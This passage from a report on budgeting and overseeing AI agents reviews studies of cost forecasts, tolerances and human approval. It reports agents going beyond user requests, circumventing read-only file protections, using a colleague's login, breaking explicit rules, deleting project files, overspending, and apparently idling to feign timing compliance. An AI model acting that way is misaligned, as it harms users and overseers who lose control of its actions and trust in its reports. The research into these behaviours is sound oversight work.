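Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts could save money. They replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on 144 programming tasks under seven budgets, from 174,000 to 604,000 tokens. Under a hard cap, a run continued until it reached the budget. Under TokenCast, a run stopped as soon as the tokens it had used plus the tokens it was forecast to still need exceeded the budget.

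The same share of runs finished under both rules, and TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average. The saving was 34.6% at the tightest budget and 7.8% at the loosest, where few runs needed stopping. At a budget of 234,000 tokens, half the runs finished. If the same runs finished under both rules, TokenCast stopped the others after about 135,000 tokens on average, or 58% of the budget. A user asked for approval at that point could still save a useful number of tokens by refusing.

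The agent's own forecasts did badly in this test. Producing them used 166,000 tokens per run, which raised the average total to 300,000, compared with 215,000 for the plain hard cap. Fewer runs finished, too. The test required a new forecast after every call, so forecasting less often would have used fewer tokens.

"Finished" here means only that the recorded run reached its end. GPT-5.4 solved about 40% of these programming tasks, so many of the finished runs produced a wrong answer. Because this was a replay, nobody could approve more money. The result supports using forecasts to decide when to ask, but it doesn't show how many of the questions would have been worth answering.

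Software can detect some waste without a forecast. Bai and colleagues found that when the same model attempted the same problem several times, the expensive attempts involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, but succeeded no more often than attempts of moderate cost. Software can count these repetitions and include the count in an exception request, which would help the user distinguish a large job from an agent repeating work unnecessarily.

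### Does it help to tell the agent its budget?

If agents adjusted their work to a stated budget, exceptions would be rarer. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether they do in an experiment with 5,835 runs. In the main part, the open model Qwen3-Coder repaired 136 faulty Python functions, four times under each condition. In each round it submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests the program had passed. The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

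Adding any sentence to a model's instructions can change its behavior, so the researchers used a placebo. Some runs included a sentence stating the budget, and others included a sentence of similar length saying that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. The difference in behavior between the two sets of runs shows the effect of the budget information itself.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run |
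|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating the budget raised the success rate under the cap by 4.4 percentage points, but an irrelevant placebo sentence raised it by 7.2, so the 4.4-point gain does not show that stating the budget helps. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. Under a tighter cap, the loss was 4.2 points. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place.

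It isn't clear why the irrelevant sentence helped. The researchers tried only one wording, and a mention of evaluations may not be as neutral as it looks.

The cap cut the success rate by 20 percentage points and token use by 94%. Without it, the agent used about 9,460 more tokens per run and solved one more task in every five runs, or about 47,000 tokens for each extra task solved. With the cap, it used about 1,200 tokens per solved task. Some users would find the extra successes worth the extra tokens and others wouldn't, but users can't make that choice under a hard cap.

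These jobs were hundreds of times smaller than the coding runs in the TokenCast tests, and the model had no files to explore or work to plan. A budget might matter more to an agent that could choose between a cheap approach and an expensive one. Nabi and colleagues also tested a second open model, but it solved only 11.1% of tasks without a cap and none with one, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of stating a budget. They had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger tasks but could not afford to.

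Other tests suggest that a stated budget is a weak control. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on costly tools, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 32.8% of tasks even though its instructions included the costs. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that agents often overspent unless their training penalized overspending. One model trained with such a penalty learned to adapt to budgets that were not in its training.

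Low spending can also be a bad sign. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which has 304 tasks with a budget, some agents spent little because they stopped before buying information they needed. A user would then see a run well within its cost tolerance and might not notice that the work fell short of its scope.

Enforcement therefore belongs in the software around the agent. That software can also act before a call is made, unlike caps that check spending only afterward. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a program that estimates the size of each request from the length of its full text and blocks any that would break the limit. A cruder estimate set aside too little for requests that included tool descriptions.

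### Running time and purchases

Time needs a separate test from cost because agents err in the opposite direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents mostly overestimated how long they would take to run. An agent that forecast both would tend to raise false alarms about time and miss cost overruns. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested models on pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking task was not reliably the slower one, and found that they did no better than chance at predicting which would take them longer.

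Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It usually overran the shortest requests and typically stopped after less than a third of the requested time on the longest.

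This test is stricter than a test of time limits, because an agent that finishes early breaks an instruction to work for a full hour but stays within a one-hour limit. Good timing can also be misleading, since in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent seemed to have finished and then waited for the time to pass. For a tolerance, it is safer to measure elapsed time with a clock outside the agent, which leaves only the remaining work to estimate.

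Purchases are easier, since the agent normally knows the price before it pays. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) failed only one payment task in 80 and never overpaid or exceeded a budget. Other models were less reliable. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. Software could catch many such charges by checking receipts.

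It is harder to decide how far a price may move before the user needs to be told. In the simulated market of *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, so a 15% tolerance on each purchase would interrupt about one in seven of them. A 45% tolerance would interrupt fewer than one in twenty. But dishonest sellers overcharge by 15–70%, and if their overcharges are evenly spread, the wider tolerance would miss more than half. The simulation uses parameters measured in real traffic, but honest and dishonest prices overlap by design.

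### Doing more than the user asked

On scope, the best evidence concerns what agents do, since researchers have paid less attention to whether agents can predict their own actions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness as action materially beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorized, taking into account explicit limits and earlier approvals. A model judges each case by whether the task required the action, whether it would surprise the user, and whether it broke a stated rule or only an unspoken expectation.

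Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real programming sessions. They cut each session partway through, and another model played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. They tried three situations with each of three models, for a total of 900 audits. No model stated outright in any audit that it was being tested.

In the first situation, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 went beyond answering in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied that it had already made the change.

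In the second test, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The models tried to get around the protection in 87–94% of audits. An agent could reasonably mistake the error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files. With that rule, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra never tried to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits.

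The third situation tested whether an agent would use a colleague's login after its own had failed. Agents did so in 1–6% of audits, most often with DeepSeek. Some agents never came across the login, so the rate among those that did is probably higher.

Most of the overreach was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because Lim and Neo designed the situations to invite overreach. They used the same model family to simulate the user, judge the results and act as one of the three agents.

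A person who checked 30 of the verdicts disagreed with three, all from the questions-only situation. In each, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The judge was instructed to count any edit, while the person ignored edits that didn't affect how the program ran. The disagreement is about tolerance. With zero tolerance for changes, all three cases are exceptions, but many users would probably rather not hear about a corrected comment. If only changes to working code counted, the rates for this situation might be around half as high, though the ten cases checked from it are too few to be sure.

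Counting files changed outside a named folder would miss most of this behavior, because an agent that answers a question with an unwanted edit usually makes it inside the project. Software could instead keep the files read-only until the user asks for a change. A written rule also seems worthwhile, since it stopped two of the three models, but Kimi K3's results show that the software has to enforce it too.

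### Splitting work to stay under a limit

No published tests seem to examine whether agents split work or purchases on their own initiative to avoid an approval limit. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tests splitting, but it instructs the agent to split, so it measures whether the protective software notices. Other tests check whether an agent respects a limit it has to look up. In one task from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), an accounts assistant must notice that a recent memo halved its user's approval limit for payments.

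The closest evidence of agents studying their limits is indirect. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside service to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Knowing the deadline also helps with planning, so an agent that looks for its limit is not necessarily trying to evade it.

To test properly whether agents split jobs to avoid approval, researchers could borrow from the studies of government purchasing and give agents the same jobs under a $25 limit and a $50 limit. They would not mention splitting, and would compare the number of separate purchases and runs under each limit. If agents do split jobs to avoid approval, those costing between $25 and $50 should be split into more pieces under the lower limit. The researchers could then repeat the test with agents whose training had rewarded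 finishing without interruptions.

### Which forecasts to act on

A token-cost forecast made during the work is accurate enough to justify a question to the user, but too uncertain to justify stopping a run by itself. A forecast made before the work starts is too uncertain to support a 25% tolerance. The website agent could do a small part of the job first and let the software set the baseline from that. The request for more money should also show a range, such as "$24 to $38" instead of "$30", so the user can better see what they may be agreeing to.

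When records of similar work exist, the cost forecast should come from outside the agent, because such a forecast is cheaper and its ranges are more reliable. Someone moving one website will not have ten earlier moves to learn from, but the provider may have thousands. The provider also profits from longer runs, so users or independent auditors should be able to compare its past forecasts with the final bills. For a new kind of job, it is reasonable to start with a projection from spending and countable progress, and to use the agent's own estimate as a second opinion.

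None of these studies tested the newest models on token forecasts, and they may be better at it. Even if they are, the agent would be most useful for reporting what the software can't detect, such as a plan to import the image library next or a suspicion that the job is impossible. Because agents tend to underestimate costs, the software should give more weight to an agent's warning than to its reassurance.

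Time limits require an outside clock and the same measure of progress, though none of these studies tested an outside forecast of running time. Before each purchase, the software can compare the actual price with the limit. No forecast of scope has been tested, so the software has to check each change when the agent attempts it.

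## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

Even when a good forecast makes the agent ask at the right moment, the user can still give the wrong answer. If the website's owner approves every request without thinking, the tolerance interrupts them without protecting anything. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people supervise agents, one by varying how they gave permission and the other by varying when they checked the work.

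### A simulated day with 18 actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some travel planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

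One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model had decided beforehand which actions fitted the request. The model let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

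| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with per-action approval, but they also blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the order and type of actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

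The rules didn't clearly save time either. Participants saved time by seeing fewer prompts but spent part of it writing the rules, and the remaining difference of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. These late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and might have differed from the rest. They don't seem to explain the result, because the gaps were slightly wider without them, at 25.0 and 19.0 points among the 94 people assigned at random.

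### Approved by a person

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Most participants therefore decided very little in advance and would still have to approve each action on a shorter list.

Each of the 35 participants had seven overreaching actions, for a total of 245. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. In total, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, about nine out of ten of them with a participant's approval.

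The next table shows how often people said yes when the assistant asked. For the standing-rules group, the table includes only people whose rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreaching action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
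| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference may come from who answered the prompt. Someone who distrusts an assistant with private messages might choose "never" and so not see the prompt, which leaves more trusting people in the last column. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of overreaching actions went through under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

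Yan's data can't show why people approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" already felt like a precaution, so the later prompt seemed less important. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups' ratings, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection they have.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome, as the call to the airport seems to have been. But before the simulated day began, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an action was later asked to approve it under their "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they did. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, since $12 for insurance is easier to accept than an unnamed optional extra.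 The money and messages were also imaginary, and people might take more care with their own.

### From categories to amounts

An agent that reaches the limit of a tolerance also prompts a person, who may be just as willing to say yes. Scope tolerances most closely resemble an "ask" rule, because the website agent must ask before it changes any file outside its folder. Yan's results suggest that many users would approve such a change even if it had little to do with the move.

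If the user already knows that an action would be unacceptable, such as deleting the only backup, prohibiting it is safer than having the agent ask first. Both of the actions that accessed private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, which is understandable because they wrote their rules without knowing what the assistant would try to do. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in all.

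The experiment still does not test tolerances, because its rules sorted actions by kind, regardless of amount. An "ask" rule for spending treats the $35 ride and the $12 insurance alike. The experiment had no forecast and no approved total to compare these charges with.

Suppose the user had instead approved $35 for the day with a 25% tolerance, which sets the limit at $43.75. The assistant could book the ride without asking. The insurance would bring the total to $47, so the assistant would have to raise an exception and show the user $47 against the approved $35. If the user agreed, the lounge pass would then bring the total to $72, more than double the $35 originally approved. Yan's participants saw the $12 and $25 charges separately, and each looks small. People might well refuse more often if they saw the total, but this would need to be tested. The cost tolerance would also have missed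 the other five overreaching actions, because they cost nothing.

Categories are also harder than amounts for software to apply. To apply category rules to real tools, Yan built a separate program in which a language model assigns each tool to categories based on its description. In a simulation, "never" rules applied this way let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. The participants did not encounter these errors, because Yan had assigned the category of every action by hand.

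### Checks at planned points

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when a person should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each, including booking a hotel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. In most runs, the person checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the history from the beginning to find the first mistake. The person then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent had to redo everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end for their first check.

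People missed an error in five of the 40 runs. Two of these runs involved hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error. For instance, an agent sometimes picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. With a tolerance on the room price, the user would at least have known whether the extra cost needed a decision.

Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a model that places checks to minimize the expected time for the whole task. Its four inputs are how long a check takes, how long the user takes to inspect one past step, how long the agent takes to redo a step, and the probability that each step is correct. The researchers assume that after one mistake every later step is wrong too, and that the user never needs to look back past the last confirmed step.

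For example, a user might oversee a task with ten steps. A check takes 20 seconds, inspecting a past step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The user will check the result at the end and is considering another check after step 5.

- If the first mistake is in steps 1 to 5, the extra check prevents the agent from building five more steps on it, which saves 100 seconds.
- If the first mistake is in steps 6 to 10, the user can skip the first five steps when looking for it, which saves 15 seconds.
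- If there is no mistake, the check saves nothing.

When each step has a 90% chance of being right, the probabilities of the first two cases are about 41% and 24%. The expected saving is about 45 seconds, well above the 20 seconds the check takes. When each step has a 98% chance of being right, the expected saving drops to about 11 seconds, so the check isn't worth making. This simplified example ignores the chance of further mistakes while the agent redoes its work. The full model includes that chance and computes the best set of checks by working backward from the last step.

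The model also puts more checks where mistakes are more likely. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed checks closer together around a group of four unreliable steps. When all steps were equally reliable, it scheduled a check after nearly every step if reliability was 70% or below, and only the final check if reliability was 99%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them.

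The saving depended on where the mistake was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. All the runs in this comparison contained a planted mistake. In a run without one, extra checks can only add time, so the average saving with a reliable agent would be smaller and could become a loss. The parameters came from agents that got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right and so finished only about a third of these tasks without error. Many current agents are more reliable.

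These checks resemble the gates in a project plan more than exceptions, because the model fixes their positions in advance from the agent's average reliability. A user could combine checks and exceptions, for example by checking the website after the agent has moved the first few pages, and after that only if the forecast exceeds the tolerance. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single final check and did not give participants a version in which a forecast triggered the checks.

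The participants also misjudged which tasks needed supervision. Many thought that filling a shopping cart was trivial and wanted few checks, although agents often got it wrong. A user who sets tolerances by intuition could make the same mistake and give agents the most freedom on tasks that only look easy.

### When "exception" means a veto

Researchers in aviation studied similar questions decades before language models existed, but they often used "management by exception" in a different sense. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), reproduce a widely used ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually call level 5 "management by consent"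 and level 6 "management by exception".

The difference matters most when the person does not answer, because under a veto system the machine then acts. A developer who took the term from a manual on drones could build a system in which the agent may overspend if the user does not respond. Yan suggests such a countdown for actions the user can easily undo. This seems reasonable for moving an email to the trash, but much less so for spending another $10.

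Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each one, either an instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the instruction wrongly. The pilots could refuse consent, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

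In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes automation that does more than the pilot expects. When a pilot selects a different runway in the flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits for the approach, because they may no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. A website owner who approves "update the contact form" could similarly miss that the new form sends every message to an outside company.

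Providing the right information wasn't always enough for people to catch a problem. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson's dissertation from the same year, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control also contributed to missed conflicts. So did low trust in the automation, which is harder to explain. An exception request should therefore put the change in cost or scope at the top and mention side effects even if they cost nothing.

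In one simulation, a single operator supervised four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The veto form of management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. The amount of supervision that gives the best average performance can therefore differ from the amount that best limits serious mistakes. A user may want a veto system for routine steps but require consent for anything that could do serious damage.

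Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarize several experiments in which people planned routes and assigned tasks for simulated drones. In the first, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Later experiments gave people two tasks in sequence. They finished faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was mostly manual. Ruff and Calhoun think that people with mixed levels lost track of what the machine was handling. The same could happen to a user whose agent asks about files, proceeds without asking on cost and uses a countdown for emails, which is one reason to have few kinds of rule.

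Dekker and Woods themselves used "management by exception" in a sense closer to PRINCE2's. They studied a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and have air traffic controllers step in only if something went wrong. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher looked at a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic, in which one aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting a climb. The group considered taking control of every incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then simply issuing a warning. They found a serious objection to each option and eventually wondered whether they needed to do anything.

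Dekker and Woods concluded that early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention leaves little time to act. They thought an alarm at a fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because designers typically set the threshold too low or too high. This was a discussion among six people with no comparison group. Software agents also differ from aircraft in that they can usually stop and wait when they reach their tolerance, whereas aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks about an alarm.

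Their proposed remedy still seems useful. They want the machine to report continuously on how much difficulty it is having, so that the person isn't surprised when it needs help. PRINCE2's regular reports do something similar. The website agent could display its latest forecast where the user can glance at it, and ask for a response only when the forecast exceeds the tolerance.

### Whether rarer requests get better answers

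Supporters of tolerances can argue that a person who gets two requests a day will think about both, while a person who gets two hundred will click through them. This seems plausible, and some of the evidence fits. Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, but plans differ from single actions in more than frequency. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more when they were short of time, but their time pressure did not come from a large number of requests.

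Yan's experiment allows a closer comparison, because the groups with per-action approval and automated review both had to decide on the same seven overreaching actions. The first group saw them among 18 prompts and the second among 10. The second group approved overreaching actions slightly more often, 46% against 40%, and its rate was higher for six of the seven. It should have approved them less often if people make better decisions when requests are rarer. With so few participants, the difference could be chance.

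The second group seems to have spent longer on each decision. Dividing the average time by the number of prompts gives 12 seconds for automated review and about 8 for per-action approval. However, seven of the ten prompts under automated review concerned overreach, which may take longer to judge than a routine calendar entry. The participants also knew that a model had screened the actions, so some may have treated a prompt as a warning and others may have assumed that anything really bad would never reach them. Eighteen prompts in one short session are too few to cause the fatigue that users of real agents describe.

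Requests that come less often can also be harder to judge. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, people spent 38% less time on each check when the checks were spread through the task, because they had only a few recent steps to consider. Those who checked only at the end had to make sense of the whole history, and some said they didn't know where to begin. An exception may also come after an hour of work that the user hasn't followed. A clear summary would help, though the user would then depend on whoever writes it. Olson adds that people perform worst when they have either too much or too little to do, since boredom also makes them miss problems. If so, someone who gets one request a month may not review it more attentively than someone who gets one a day.

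If asking users less often doesn't improve their judgment, the best tolerance may be wider than it seems. In the earlier example, the break-even figure rose from 32% to 45% for a user who noticed only half of the overruns they would refuse. It would be 55% for a user who refused only a third of them, about the rate at which Yan's standing-rules group refused overreach. An agent with such a user should rely more on hard caps and prohibitions.

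None of these experiments varied how often people were asked while keeping the requests themselves the same. To do this, researchers could give participants $40 to pay for an agent's work and let them keep whatever was left. One group would approve every purchase, a second would hear only about forecasts more than 25% over the baseline, and a third only about those more than 75% over. Every group would also face the same two requests, for which the researchers would know the right answers. Participants should approve the first, in which an extra $16 would complete a website that earned them a $20 bonus, and reject the second, in which the same $16 would complete one that earned them only $5.

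Half of each group should see the running total and half only the latest amount. Otherwise, a better result under a tolerance might come from seeing the total rather than from getting fewer prompts. The experiment should also last several weeks, with enough routine work between the two requests for habits to form. Researchers would have to count both the bad overruns that people approved and the good ones they refused, because counting only refusals would make people who refused both requests look careful.

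## What users report about plan departures, spending and approval requests

The participants in Yan's experiment supervised a scripted assistant that spent imaginary money. Many people now use agents on their own accounts and files, and some describe online what went wrong. Their posts are good evidence that a problem exists and often show how it arose, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because someone whose agent kept to the plan has little reason to post.

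### Departures from plans and instructions

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up 23 categories of failure, starting from posts they had read themselves, and had a language model apply the categories to the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that two of the researchers also labeled, about 95% of its labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

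Violations of explicit instructions made up 13.0% of the failures, and departures from the expected course of work another 11.5%. In one post, which the researchers paraphrased, a user approves a plan and the agent "quietly does something else". The 11.5% also includes unwritten steps that users expect, such as testing a fix, so departures from an approved plan are probably a smaller share.

Mittal and colleagues also showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced them. The answers were unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. For instance, excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the reported failures, but 13 of the 16 people who rated that category had experienced it.

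Records of whole sessions avoid part of this problem because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions of programmers working with agents. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these and gone beyond the request in 10%. About 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust, and 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

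Bug reports describe much more serious problems. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Language models narrowed these to 789, and three people read those and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 60% of the failures high or critical in severity. The two studies used different scales, but much of the gap is probably because few people file bug reports about small annoyances.

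The session records are also biased. The programmers chose to make them public, and anyone who fixed a mistake without commenting left no objection for the model to detect. The model also matched the experts' judgment of severity only 64% of the time.

Broken constraints grew as a share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, while failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of those on Reddit. These trends don't necessarily conflict, because each share also depends on what else people complain about. On Reddit, complaints about when agents stop and the resources they use grew over the same period, and Tang and colleagues had no category for wasted resources.

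### Spending that nobody was watching

The largest category of failures on Reddit, at 15.4%, was agents continuing to run without making progress. Another 9.1% involved spending far more time or money than the task justified.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The researchers gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026. A language model selected accounts of first-hand use and labeled 73,093 of them by what the user cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the user got what they wanted. Users got what they wanted in 55% of the labeled accounts, but in only 35% of the 9,483 about what the agent consumed and cost, the lowest share for any part of the agent.

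Six people checked the labels on 400 posts, but they could see the model's answers first, which may have inflated the measured agreement. The percentages are of posts, not users, so one angry user could be counted many times.

One user discovered that they were "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". A heartbeat is a routine run in which the agent checks whether it has anything to do, and Sonnet is one of Anthropic's paid models. If each heartbeat cost five cents, the total would be $2.40 a day, or $72 a month. A tolerance on each run would never be exceeded, because every heartbeat is short and costs the usual amount, so the user would also need a limit on the monthly total.

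Another user set an alert at 40,000 tokens, which was meant to make the agent shorten its record of the conversation to under 20,000. The agent still read more than 100,000 tokens per message, even when the user typed only "test". Ma and colleagues conclude that an agent should have a ceiling it must stay within, rather than an alert the user must watch. This seems right for spending while the user is away, although they did not test it. Like any hard cap, the ceiling works better if a forecast first prompts the agent to ask the user.

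### Requests that users repeat, miss or ignore

OpenClaw users also complained about approval requests. One asked how to stop a computer from requesting permission for things they had just told the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. An agent that must ask before exceeding a tolerance could wait indefinitely if nobody sees its request. Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval last as long as the work stays within its scope, and that requests arrive through the channel the agent already uses to reach the user. For the website owner, that might be a text message.

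On Reddit, complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking outnumbered complaints that it asked too much by more than three to one (4.2% of failures against 1.2%). But the experienced users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, and people probably post less about things they consider trivial, so the gap doesn't show that agents should ask more often.

Interviews can reveal some of these everyday irritations. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, and grouped their answers into themes. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described clicking through familiar prompts without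 looking closely.

In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default, while 48% said they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted those with strong opinions. People may also overstate how careful they are, and participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions that went beyond the request.

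Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This is a problem for software that estimates the chance of refusal from a user's past decisions, as the break-even rule would require. If a tired user approves ten overruns in a row, the software would estimate a very low chance of refusal and widen the tolerance, just when the user has stopped checking. It would be safer to use decisions the user took some time over, or to ask the user later whether the extra money was worth it.

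The survey offers some support for requesting approval only when work departs from its plan. About 64% of respondents said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and requests limited to departures should usually be unexpected, unless the tolerance is too narrow.

Approval problems also appear in reports of serious damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them from GitHub. They labeled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and approval prompts that didn't make an action's effect clear were a factor in 31. For example, a prompt may ask the user to approve running a setup script without showing what the script will do.

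These numbers can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than asking for approval, because nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval ended well. Also, 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness that had not yet caused any known harm.

One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The protection was still off after that job was done, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another user asked Anthropic for automatic approval that would expire after a set time, task or number of steps, which is close to asking for a tolerance.

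### Four cases tested against a tolerance

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up a small database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month and created other services the developer didn't need. Six months later, the developer found a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

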